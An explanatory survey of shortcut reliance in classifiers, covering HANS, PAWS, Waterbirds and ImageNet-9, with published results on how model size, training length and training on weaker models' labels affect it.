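# Shortcut reliance in weaker models and its transfer to strong models trained on their labels

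## Shortcuts, the inputs that break them, and training on a weaker model's labels

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into categories. Training on labelled examples teaches it to rely on whatever features help predict the label, including some that have little to do with what the label means. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can tell the two animals apart fairly well from the background alone. Researchers use the terms shortcut and spurious cue for a feature like this, which occurs with the label in most of the training data but does not determine it.

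Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. If it does, the label is "entailment"; the other labels are "contradiction" and "neutral". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces a problem in NLI with two premises, "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge". They contain the same words, but only the first implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A program that answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise gives that answer for both premises, and is wrong about the second.

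An input on which the shortcut points to the wrong label is a counterexample. Counterexamples usually make up a small part of a dataset, called the minority group, and the rest is the majority group. In MNLI, a crowdsourced NLI collection with about 393,000 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right on 89% of those pairs. Even the 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can fit those 133 by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the overlap rule. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) instead counts 727 MNLI pairs that are not entailments even though every hypothesis word appears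 in the premise. By either count, the minority group is under 0.2% of the training set.

Shortcut reliance barely lowers a model's score on an ordinary test set, because the test set comes from the same source as the training data and has the same small share of counterexamples. Researchers therefore build challenge sets, which are test sets with many counterexamples.

Pretraining is a long first phase of training on a large general collection of text or images, usually without labels for any particular task. Fine-tuning is a shorter second phase on labelled examples of the task at hand. BERT, a language model used throughout this literature, was pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text, and researchers then add one output layer and fine-tune it on MNLI or another dataset. A model can therefore be "small" because it has fewer adjustable parameters or because it had less pretraining. These can vary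 separately. For example, RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

Recent language models still rely on shortcuts, as the models of 2019 did. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked recent models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They found that the popularity of the names and their order in the question strongly influenced the answers, especially in smaller models.

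### HANS and PAWS: the same words, another meaning

HANS, a challenge set by McCoy and colleagues, targets three rules that a model might learn from MNLI. Each rule in the table is a special case of the one above it.

| Rule | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
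| Subsequence | The premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | The premise implies any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000 pairs, half of them counterexamples. They chose the vocabulary so that every noun could plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, which prevents a model from solving the pairs based on which event is more likely.

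Chance on HANS is 50%, because the set has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", in equal numbers. A model that always follows the rules scores 100% on the entailed pairs and 0% on the others, which is also 50% overall, as *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) also explains. Only the accuracy on each label distinguishes this model from random guessing. MNLI has three labels, and McCoy and colleagues count both "contradiction" and "neutral" as non-entailment, so a model that picks among the three at random answers "non-entailment" two times in three. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) therefore reports the average of the accuracies on the two labels, which puts the random guesser at 50%.

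People find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists who did not know the project averaged 97%. The crowd average comes from 95 participants, after the researchers discarded another 105 who had failed simple control questions. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the overlap rules that mislead models are unlikely to explain their mistakes.

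In the original HANS study, McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: one that ignores word order, one that reads words in sequence, one that works from a grammatical parse, and BERT. All four did well on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS they labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly but mostly scored under 10% on the counterexamples. BERT did best on the lexical overlap pairs, but even there it scored only 39% when the premise contained a conjunction ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply that the actor saw the doctor) and 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

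McCoy and colleagues think BERT failed on HANS mainly because its training data, MNLI, gave it too little reason to use grammar, rather than because it lacked the grammar. Earlier work had shown that the same version of BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some way of telling subject from object. They also retrained all four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set. Scores on HANS rose steeply, except that the model without word order still failed wherever order was essential.

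A model could get that result by memorising templates, so the researchers also held some templates back. BERT handled some of the missing templates but failed badly on others. After training with non-entailed passive sentences and no entailed ones, it scored 0% on the entailed passives. Adding counterexamples can apparently replace one crude rule with another. BERT was also the only one of the four models with large-scale pretraining, and the researchers could not tell whether its modest lead came from that or from its architecture.

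*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) targets a shortcut in paraphrase detection, as HANS does in inference. The task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and a model can rely on word overlap because sentences with the same words usually do. Among the roughly 1,000 pairs in the Quora Question Pairs collection whose words match exactly, only 20% are not paraphrases. *PAWS* supplies more pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

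Zhang and colleagues generated the PAWS pairs in two ways. In the first, a program swapped words or phrases of the same type within a real sentence, such as two place names or two adjectives, and a language model filtered out results that did not read naturally. Swapping tends to change the meaning, so to get true paraphrases they also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, keeping versions with nearly the same words, at least half of them in a changed order. Five people then judged each pair, and only pairs on which at least four agreed were kept. The full dataset has 108,463 pairs. PAWS sentences are also longer than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 by the count of Tu and colleagues, and they were not generated from a handful of templates.

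PAWS, unlike HANS, has uneven labels, which makes its chance baseline less clear. Random guessing scores 50% on both, but only 31.3% of the Quora-based PAWS pairs are paraphrases, as are 44.2% of the main Wikipedia set. The Quora-based test portion, which many later studies use, has only 677 pairs. If it has the same mix as the full Quora-based set, a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores about 31% and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" about 69%. After fine-tuning on the Quora questions, BERT scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs and 33.5% on the Quora-based PAWS pairs. A score in the thirties is thus close to what a model relying only on the shortcut would get, and well below random guessing.

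### Waterbirds and ImageNet-9: the object and its background

In the Waterbirds dataset, the shortcut is the background of the photograph. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used the outlines supplied with a set of bird photographs to cut out the birds and paste them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

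In the validation and test sets, unlike in the training set, Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird equally over the two backgrounds, so that the rare combinations have enough images for a reliable measurement. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. Some of the labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests its method on both the original dataset and a corrected version.

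On Waterbirds, a classifier that looks only at the background scores 50%, no better than random guessing, if every test image counts equally. But Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their share of the training set when they report average accuracy, and under that weighting the background-only classifier scores 95%. A model can therefore have a high average accuracy without having learned anything about birds.

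ImageNet-9 has no such planted correlation. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made it by grouping part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. Random guessing gives 11.1% accuracy.

They then separated object from background and produced seven altered versions of every image. Three keep only the background, with the object blacked out or covered by background tiles, and one keeps only the object. The remaining three place the object on a background from another image of the same class (Mixed-Same), a random class (Mixed-Rand), or the next class in the list (Mixed-Next). In Mixed-Next, the background always matches a wrong class.

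Models that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy on the original images, so backgrounds carry a good deal of information about the class. To measure how much an ordinary model relies on that information, they calculate the BG-gap, which is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Using Mixed-Same as the baseline instead of the original images matters because cutting and pasting leaves traces that could lower accuracy by themselves.

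### Two measures of reliance

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the model handles worst. Waterbirds has four combinations. Suppose a classifier gives these results on 1,000 invented photographs:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 190 | 95% |
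| Waterbird on land | 60 | 30 | 50% |

It gets 945 right, so its average accuracy is 94.5%, but its worst-group accuracy is 50%. Real models show the same kind of gap. Sagawa and colleagues used standard training on Waterbirds with an image model (ResNet50), which classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group, so studies report the BG-gap or plain accuracy for it.

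For text, *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) uses the HEUR score, which is accuracy on test items where the shortcut gives the right answer minus accuracy on the counterexamples. A higher score means more reliance on the shortcut, and a model that always follows it scores 100. A model that correctly labels 96% of the entailed HANS pairs and 30% of the non-entailed pairs has a HEUR score of 66 and an overall accuracy of 63%. A model that correctly labels 63% of each kind has the same overall accuracy but a HEUR score of 0.

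The score has a blind spot, since a coin also gets 0. A low HEUR score is good news only alongside decent accuracy.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

A weak model's errors matter more when its output becomes another model's training data, as in weak-to-strong training. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, credit the method to Burns and colleagues and connect it to the worry about whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model stands in for the people. The procedure has four steps.

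1. Fine-tune the weak model, the teacher, on a small set of examples with gold labels, meaning labels known to be correct, usually from careful human checking.
2. Freeze the teacher and run it on a larger set of new, unlabelled inputs. Its predictions are the weak labels, which many papers call pseudolabels.
3. Fine-tune the strong model, the student, on those inputs with the weak labels as targets. The student gets no gold labels at all.
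4. Test both models on the same held-out examples with gold labels. The weak-to-strong gain is the student's score minus the teacher's.

The student's gain over its teacher depends on how accuracy is measured. If the teacher averages 90% with 50% on its worst group, and the student averages 93% with 45% on its worst group, the student gains 3 points in average accuracy but loses 5 in worst-group accuracy. "Weak" and "strong" are relative. Liu and colleagues paired five pretrained image models and used accuracy on each dataset to choose which model in a pair taught the other. Knowledge distillation, a better-known technique, works in the opposite direction, with a large model producing labels for a small one.

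Do smaller or less pretrained models rely on shortcuts more than larger ones? And when a strong model trains on a weak model's labels, does it adopt the weak model's shortcut or correct it? The answer to the second question doesn't follow from the answer to the first, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose a teacher that relies heavily on the overlap rule labels 10,000 sentence pairs, of which 500 are counterexamples to the rule. It labels the other 9,500 pairs correctly and gets 400 of the counterexamples wrong. A student that simply applied the overlap rule would match these weak labels on 9,900 pairs, while one that had learned the real relation between the sentences would match them on 9,600. With gold labels, the student using the rule would match on 9,500 pairs and the other student on all 10,000. A student that fits the weak labels closely enough will therefore move towards the shortcut.

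But the margin is only 3 points, and the two solutions give identical answers on 95% of the data. If pretraining has made the real relation easier for the student to learn, the student may learn it and treat the 400 bad labels as noise. If the answer to the first question is yes, the number of bad labels is large, but that does not determine which solution the student learns. Liu and colleagues found that students outperformed their biased teachers in some conditions but not in others.

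## The case that small models lean on shortcuts more

The strongest evidence that small models rely more on shortcuts comes from three studies of language models, published between 2020 and 2022. In each, researchers fine-tuned pretrained models of different sizes on the same data and tested them on inputs where word overlap is misleading. The smallest model almost always relied on the overlap, and larger ones usually did so less. These results only cover models with up to 355 million parameters, a modest size even in 2022.

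### HANS accuracy from 4 million to 355 million parameters

For *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers fine-tuned ten models on MNLI and tested them on HANS without further training. The models are six versions of BERT, two sizes of RoBERTa and two of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer and so has few parameters for its depth. The researchers ran everything with two training programs, the standard one from the Hugging Face library and their own. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over at least three runs per model.

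| Model | Parameters | MNLI, standard code | HANS, standard code | MNLI, own code | HANS, own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4M | 64.5 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3M | 72.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1M | 76.5 | 50.4 | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7M | 79.6 | 51.0 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110M | 83.7 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340M | 85.9 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
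| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 87.5 | 73.1 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 90.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11M | 83.1 | 66.6 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17M | 85.1 | 70.6 | 85.5 | 70.5 |

BERT-tiny's HANS score of 50 comes from applying the overlap rule to nearly every pair, not from guessing. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, fine-tuned the same 4-million-parameter model on MNLI and reported the two halves of HANS separately. Over six runs, it correctly labelled 99.8% of the pairs that fit the rule and 0.44% of the counterexamples. BERT-base scored 98.1% and 26.7%.

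From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, the number of parameters grows more than ninefold and MNLI accuracy rises by 13 to 15 points, but the HANS score stays at or below 52.3%. It jumps only in larger models, and Bhargava and colleagues conclude that size helps only past a certain threshold. Where the threshold lies depends on the training code. BERT-base scores 69% on HANS with the researchers' own code, so the jump comes between BERT-medium and BERT-base. With the standard code BERT-base scores only 54%, and the jump comes at a larger size.

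The model is the same in both columns, so the difference must come from details of the training. Other published HANS scores for BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5% at the time. The scores that Sanh and colleagues report for the two halves of HANS average 62.4%, and in *UNMASK* (2026), a study of how to discover shortcuts in text classifiers, ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base gave 52.4%. The table also has only two BERT sizes above the plateau, each about three times as large as the one before, so a steep but gradual rise would produce much the same table as a true threshold.

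ALBERT-base is the obvious exception. It has about as many parameters as BERT-mini but scores 15 points or more above it on HANS. Bhargava and colleagues take this as a sign that sharing weights between layers works, so that each parameter in ALBERT does more than one in BERT. RoBERTa-base doesn't fit a simple rule about size either, since it matches BERT-large on HANS under both programs with about a third of the parameters.

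The claim still holds in these cases if "small" means weak at the task. Sorting the models by MNLI accuracy instead of parameter count gives a clearer pattern. Every model at 80% or below on MNLI scores between 50 and 52.3 on HANS. Above 83%, the HANS score rises with MNLI accuracy in nearly every case, and the one clear outlier is BERT-base under the standard code. ALBERT-base fits the pattern because it is about as accurate as BERT-base on MNLI. This version is looser than the claim that models with more parameters rely less on shortcuts, but it fits all ten models. It also doesn't explain what makes a model strong.

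In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained only small added modules, called adapters. BERT-base scored 51.0% on HANS, BERT-large 57.2%, RoBERTa-base 57.2% and RoBERTa-large 75.9%. The larger model in each family again did better, though these are single runs and all scored lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### The mistakes of the smallest model

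Accuracy on HANS shows whether a model follows the overlap rule on examples designed so that the rule gives the wrong answer, but not how much the rule matters on ordinary data. Sanh and colleagues examined this because they wanted to use the small model's mistakes to train a larger one. They hand-sorted 1,000 MNLI training pairs that the fine-tuned 4-million-parameter BERT had labelled wrongly with high confidence.

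| Wrong label given | Share of the 1,000 errors | Feature that Sanh and colleagues looked for | Share of the 1,000 errors with that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 51% | Premise and hypothesis share five or more words | 43% |
| Contradiction | 46% | Negation word in the hypothesis | 43% |
| Neutral | 3% | None | None |

Of these errors, 86% fit one of two cues that researchers had already found by other means. In one error, the premise says that Conservatives concede the need for some safety net and the hypothesis says the same of Democrats. The right label is "neutral", but the sentences differ by only one word and the model answered "entailment". In another, the premise has a man named Jon standing in silence and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything". The right label is "entailment", but the model answered "contradiction". The researchers also noticed that words such as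 "dull" or "boring" in the hypothesis seemed to go with "contradiction", but did not pursue this.

Two long sentences can easily share five words, many of them words like "the" and "of", so the 43% for overlap would be more informative alongside the rate for MNLI as a whole. The negation figure is harder to dismiss, since it covers nearly all the wrong "contradiction" answers. But the sorting covers only the small model's confident errors, so it cannot show that a larger model's are different.

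A second test set for that comparison is the "hard" part of MNLI, which contains only pairs whose label a model cannot predict accurately from the hypothesis alone, so cues like negation help much less. The small model's accuracy fell from 66.9% on ordinary MNLI to 46.7% on the hard part, a loss of 20 points. BERT-base's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.0%, a loss of under 8 points. This result adds to the argument because it involves a different cue and comes from real MNLI pairs that people wrote.

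Sanh and colleagues also planted their own cue in 20,000 MNLI training pairs by putting a digit before each hypothesis (0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral). The digit matched the correct label in a chosen share of the pairs and a wrong label in the rest. At test time the digit was random. As the share of correct digits rose, the small model's test accuracy fell quickly, to a reported 0% when 90% of the training digits were correct. A model that only copied the random digit would still be right about a third of the time, so the 0% is hard to reconcile with the described setup, and the downward trend is more reliable evidence than that figure.

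The planted digit is less useful for comparing model sizes, because BERT-base also lost accuracy under ordinary training as the digit became more reliable. The larger model apparently relies on such a simple cue too, at least when trained on only 20,000 pairs.

Their fact-checking results fit the position less well. The task is to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, and in the rebalanced test set the wording of the claim doesn't help. BERT-base dropped from 85.6% to 55.1% on that set, and the small model dropped from 69.4% to 43.1%. The larger model scored higher on both sets but lost 30 points, compared with 26 for the small model. If reliance on a shortcut is measured by the size of the drop, the two models relied on the wording of the claim about equally.

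### Three tasks, with short and long training

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar measured the effect of model size across several tasks. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which is similar to the other two but has a different pretraining task. They fine-tuned each model six times, varying the random seed and usually the learning rate, and reported the median. They tested the models after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and after six.

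Bandel and colleagues used the 10,000 lexical overlap pairs from HANS, the 677 Quora-based PAWS pairs, and a test set they built called ALSQA. ALSQA is based on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension collection in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Trained crowd workers reworded questions that shared few words with their passage, keeping the meaning, until nearly all the content words came from the passage. A model that relies on overlap will call such a question answerable because its words appear in the passage. For example, a passage describing the borders of southern California doesn't answer the question "What is at the south border with Arizona?" ALSQA has 365 questions, about half of them answerable.

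After one epoch, BERT-base correctly labelled 97.3% of the consistent HANS pairs, which fit the overlap rule, and 3.6% of the counterexamples. Its HEUR score is the difference, 97.3 − 3.6 = 93.7, and a higher score means more reliance on overlap. BERT-large scored 91.1 − 27.6 = 63.5. Validation accuracy in the table is measured on held-out data from the same source as the training set.

| Test set | Model | Validation accuracy, 1 epoch | HEUR, 1 epoch | Validation accuracy, 6 epochs | HEUR, 6 epochs |
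|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | BERT-tiny | 64.0 | 99.7 | 68.6 | 94.9 |
| HANS | BERT-base | 83.8 | 93.7 | 84.5 | 18.5 |
| HANS | BERT-large | 84.9 | 63.5 | 85.8 | 14.6 |
| HANS | RoBERTa-base | 85.9 | 89.7 | 87.1 | 21.2 |
| HANS | RoBERTa-large | 87.8 | 18.4 | 89.3 | 7.2 |
| PAWS | RoBERTa-base | 89.4 | 84.4 | 91.6 | 68.2 |
| PAWS | RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 76.0 | 91.9 | 70.9 |
| PAWS | ELECTRA-small | 87.7 | 87.0 | 90.1 | 81.0 |
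| PAWS | ELECTRA-base | 90.0 | 71.8 | 91.8 | 54.4 |
| PAWS | ELECTRA-large | 90.8 | 74.5 | 92.5 | 51.7 |
| ALSQA | ELECTRA-small | 72.3 | 58.1 | 72.9 | 57.1 |
| ALSQA | ELECTRA-base | 83.5 | 37.1 | 83.5 | 35.9 |
| ALSQA | ELECTRA-large | 90.3 | 18.1 | 91.0 | 18.8 |

For RoBERTa-large after six epochs, the paper reports a HEUR score of 4.2, but its accuracies for that model, 99.6% and 92.4%, differ by 7.2 points. The table above omits BERT-mini and BERT-medium because the published changes between epochs add up only if those two rows are swapped in one block. Either way, one of the two scored 71.2 after one epoch, well below BERT-base's 93.7, so even on HANS, reliance on overlap does not fall with every increase in size.

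After one epoch, base and large models differ greatly on HANS, especially for RoBERTa. After six epochs, the HEUR scores for BERT are much closer, at 18.5 for BERT-base and 14.6 for BERT-large. These scores can understate the effect of size because HEUR is the gap between accuracy on consistent pairs and accuracy on counterexamples, and it doesn't measure overall accuracy. BERT-base ended with 62.0% on the consistent pairs and 43.5% on the counterexamples. The five additional epochs greatly reduced its reliance on the overlap rule but raised its average accuracy by only 2.3 points, from 50.5% to 52.8%.

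BERT-large's accuracies ended at 82.6% and 68.0%, an average of 75.3%, up from 59.4%. Training nearly closed the HEUR gap between the two sizes, but their accuracy gap grew from 9 points to over 22. BERT-tiny's accuracy and HEUR score barely changed. For HANS, the case that small models rely more on shortcuts is therefore stronger than the HEUR scores alone suggest.

Size helps least on PAWS. ELECTRA-small relies on overlap more than the larger ELECTRA models, but ELECTRA-large scores slightly worse than ELECTRA-base after one epoch and slightly better after six. RoBERTa-large scores better than RoBERTa-base after one epoch and worse after six. These differences between base and large may be noise, since they are mostly under 3 points and a single pair among the 191 paraphrases in the set is worth half a point. No model in this range of sizes came close to solving PAWS. The best, ELECTRA-large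 after six epochs, had an accuracy of 56.6%, while always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 72%, because only 28.2% of the pairs are paraphrases.

The effect is clearest on ALSQA. On the answerable questions, where overlap helps, all three ELECTRA sizes get about 90% right. On the unanswerable questions, the models, from smallest to largest, score 31.4%, 53.7% and 71.4% after one epoch, and further training barely changes these scores.

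Bandel and colleagues also trained models on SQuAD's original task of marking the answer in the passage. For both ELECTRA and RoBERTa, the large version scored better than the base version in every comparison. The smallest ELECTRA scored better than the base version once, after six epochs, with a HEUR score of 26.0 compared with 31.2 for the base version.

They conclude that larger and longer-trained models rely consistently less on overlap, and they contrast this with the earlier result from Tu and colleagues, which they read as a marginal effect. "Consistently" fits the results on HANS and ALSQA but is too strong for PAWS. They trace the advantage of large models to something already present after pretraining, and the evidence for that is more relevant to why size might matter than to whether it does.

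### What validation accuracy hides

After one epoch on MNLI, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large differ by 1.9 points in validation accuracy but by almost 72 points on the HANS counterexamples, where RoBERTa-base scores 9.7% and RoBERTa-large 81.4%. A comparison on ordinary data alone would show only a small difference between them.

The reason is that MNLI has so few counterexamples. If the 9,815 validation pairs have the same mix as the training set, at most about 18 of them are counterexamples, and a model could get all 18 wrong and lose less than 0.2 points of accuracy. Between BERT-tiny and BERT-medium, by contrast, validation accuracy improves a great deal while HANS accuracy stays flat. A model can evidently become much better at MNLI before it improves at all on the pairs that break the rule.

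Two copies of the same model can have nearly the same validation accuracy but rely on shortcuts to very different degrees. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the validation set, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of its pairs on average. But their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the lexical overlap counterexamples in HANS, and from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor").

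Claims about size need care because a small model could beat a large one by chance. Bhargava and colleagues report how much their runs varied, and the size effect mostly holds up. With the standard code, BERT-base averages 54.0% (standard deviation 0.8) and BERT-large 72.0% (standard deviation 2.0), so the gap is far larger than the spread. With their own code, BERT-base averages 69% (standard deviation 4) and BERT-large 77.8% (standard deviation 2.4), so scores from individual runs of the two models could well overlap.

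The four smallest BERTs barely vary across seeds, with standard deviations on HANS of 0.4 or less under both training programs. No seed in these runs raised a small model well above 50%, whereas BERT-base seems to be near the point where the seed determines the result. This may be the best evidence that the plateau at 50% is a real feature of small models.

### Where the evidence is thin

Most of the evidence for this case comes from HANS, which is less varied than one would expect from 30,000 pairs. McCoy and colleagues built the lexical overlap counterexamples behind the HEUR scores from only five templates, one each for swapped subjects and objects, prepositional phrases, relative clauses, conjunctions and passives. A model that learns to handle one of these constructions can gain up to 20 points. A jump in HANS scores could therefore mean that a model has learned one or two grammatical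 patterns rather than stopped relying on overlap in general.

The other two test sets, ALSQA and PAWS, do not come from templates of this kind. The effect of size is clear on ALSQA but nearly disappears between base and large models on PAWS. Both sets are small, so neither result outweighs the other.

The models, BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, also share a general design and date from within about two years of one another. Bandel and colleagues acknowledge that they draw a broad claim from a small sample of models, and that they did most of the work two years before publishing it, by which time their models no longer counted as large. Si and colleagues report in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) that RoBERTa and the far larger GPT-3 performed similarly on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI. If that is right, the gains from size on this test may flatten out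 soon after 355 million parameters, where the three studies stop.

Word overlap is the cue in nearly all of these results. The negation errors and the hard part of MNLI extend the case to cues in the hypothesis, but the fact-checking result does not support it. Bandel and colleagues explicitly decline to make claims about shortcuts other than word overlap.

Word overlap still affects much newer models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined the numerical representations of sentences in models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They tested whether a sentence lies closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Failures occurred at every depth of the models, though less often in the later layers. They did not set out to compare model sizes, so their result neither supports nor undermines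 the trend.

*Caliper* (2026) presents a bigger problem for this claim. It measures how much accuracy models lose on reasoning questions when familiar nouns in them are replaced. On the CRASS benchmark, small models run locally lost 27.0 points on average and nine frontier models lost 29.6. On e-CARE, the losses were 11.1 and 18.0 points. The frontier models had more accuracy to lose, since they started at 90 to 96% on CRASS. But by this measure they depend on surface wording at least as much as the small models do.

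## The case that large models take shortcuts too, sometimes more often

Larger models have two abilities that can make shortcuts a bigger problem. They can memorise the few counterexamples in their training data, so that these no longer reduce their reliance on the shortcut. They can also pick up a pattern from a handful of examples in a prompt, even one the user didn't intend. The best evidence for the first effect comes from image classifiers. The best evidence for the second comes from language models with up to several hundred billion parameters, whereas the fine-tuning studies of word overlap only cover models with up to 355 million.

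### Memorising the counterexamples

A model is overparameterized when it is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. Making such a model even larger usually improves its average test accuracy. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tests whether it also improves accuracy on the worst group, the one the model classifies least accurately. The paper uses two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the shortcut, because blond men are rare in the training set.

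For CelebA, they trained an image network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, so only the classifier's size changed.

Sagawa and colleagues also changed how much each example counts in training. Ordinary training counts every example equally, so the few waterbirds on land have almost no influence. They divided each example's weight by its group's share of the data. An example from a group that makes up 1% of the training set then counts 100 times, and all four groups have the same total weight. This method, called reweighting, requires a record of the shortcut (here, the gender or background) for every training image. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

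| Dataset | Training | Best small model | Large models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Reweighted | 74.4% | Below 40% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | Below 50% | Below 50% |
| Waterbirds | Reweighted | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | About 56% | About 56% |

With reweighting, increasing model size raised average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets. The large models classified every rare training image correctly but did badly on new images of the same kind.

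Under ordinary training, models of every size did badly on the worst group. The experiment therefore supports the claims that increasing model size can undo the benefit of reweighting and that, without reweighting, size alone does not stop models from relying on the shortcut. It doesn't support the claim that larger models rely on the shortcut more than small ones under ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the harm by counting how many examples a model must memorise. Their simulation has 3,000 training points, of which 300 are counterexamples to the shortcut. Each point carries a noisy version of the real feature and a much cleaner version of the shortcut. A model that follows the shortcut gets the 2,700 majority points right and has to memorise the 300 counterexamples. At the noise levels they chose, a model that uses only the real feature gets about 16% of all points wrong,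 so it would have to memorise more, roughly 480.

If half the points are counterexamples, a model that uses the shortcut has to memorise 1,500 points, while one that uses the real feature still has to memorise only about 480, so a large model should learn the real feature. That matches the simulation, where large models beat every small one on the worst group once the groups were balanced. A small model cannot memorise either set, and reweighting heavily penalises its errors on the counterexamples, so it has to use the real feature.

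Sagawa and colleagues prove why training would favour less memorisation in simple linear classifiers. Among the solutions that fit the data, training ends at the one with the smallest weights, and each memorised point adds to the weights. Let n be the number of training points, m the number of counterexamples and s the strength of the random noise that the model uses to memorise points. Some solution that uses the shortcut has a squared weight size of at most a + b·m/s, while every solution that ignores the shortcut has at least c·n/s, where a, b and c are constants. When m is a tiny fraction of n, the shortcut solution has smaller weights. In the case they analyse, at most one point in 2,001 is a counterexample. A large enough model gets at least two-thirds of the group it does worst on wrong, while a small reweighted model gets less than a quarter wrong.

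The same mathematics explains why reweighting stops working. Once a linear model can fit every point, training ends at the same solution whatever the weights on the examples. Deleting majority examples does work. Sagawa and colleagues deleted them until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA, and the large model then reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. The best small model, trained with reweighting on all the data, reached 74.4% and 88.7%. After the deletion, making the model larger improved worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. The harm therefore comes from combining a large model with imbalanced data.

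The weakest assumption is that the shortcut is less noisy than the real feature. Sagawa and colleagues say a real feature could instead be accurate but complicated, which seems closer to grammar in natural language inference. The results also changed when a penalty on large weights was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. Larger models then did better on the worst group in Waterbirds, though the best CelebA model was still a small one.

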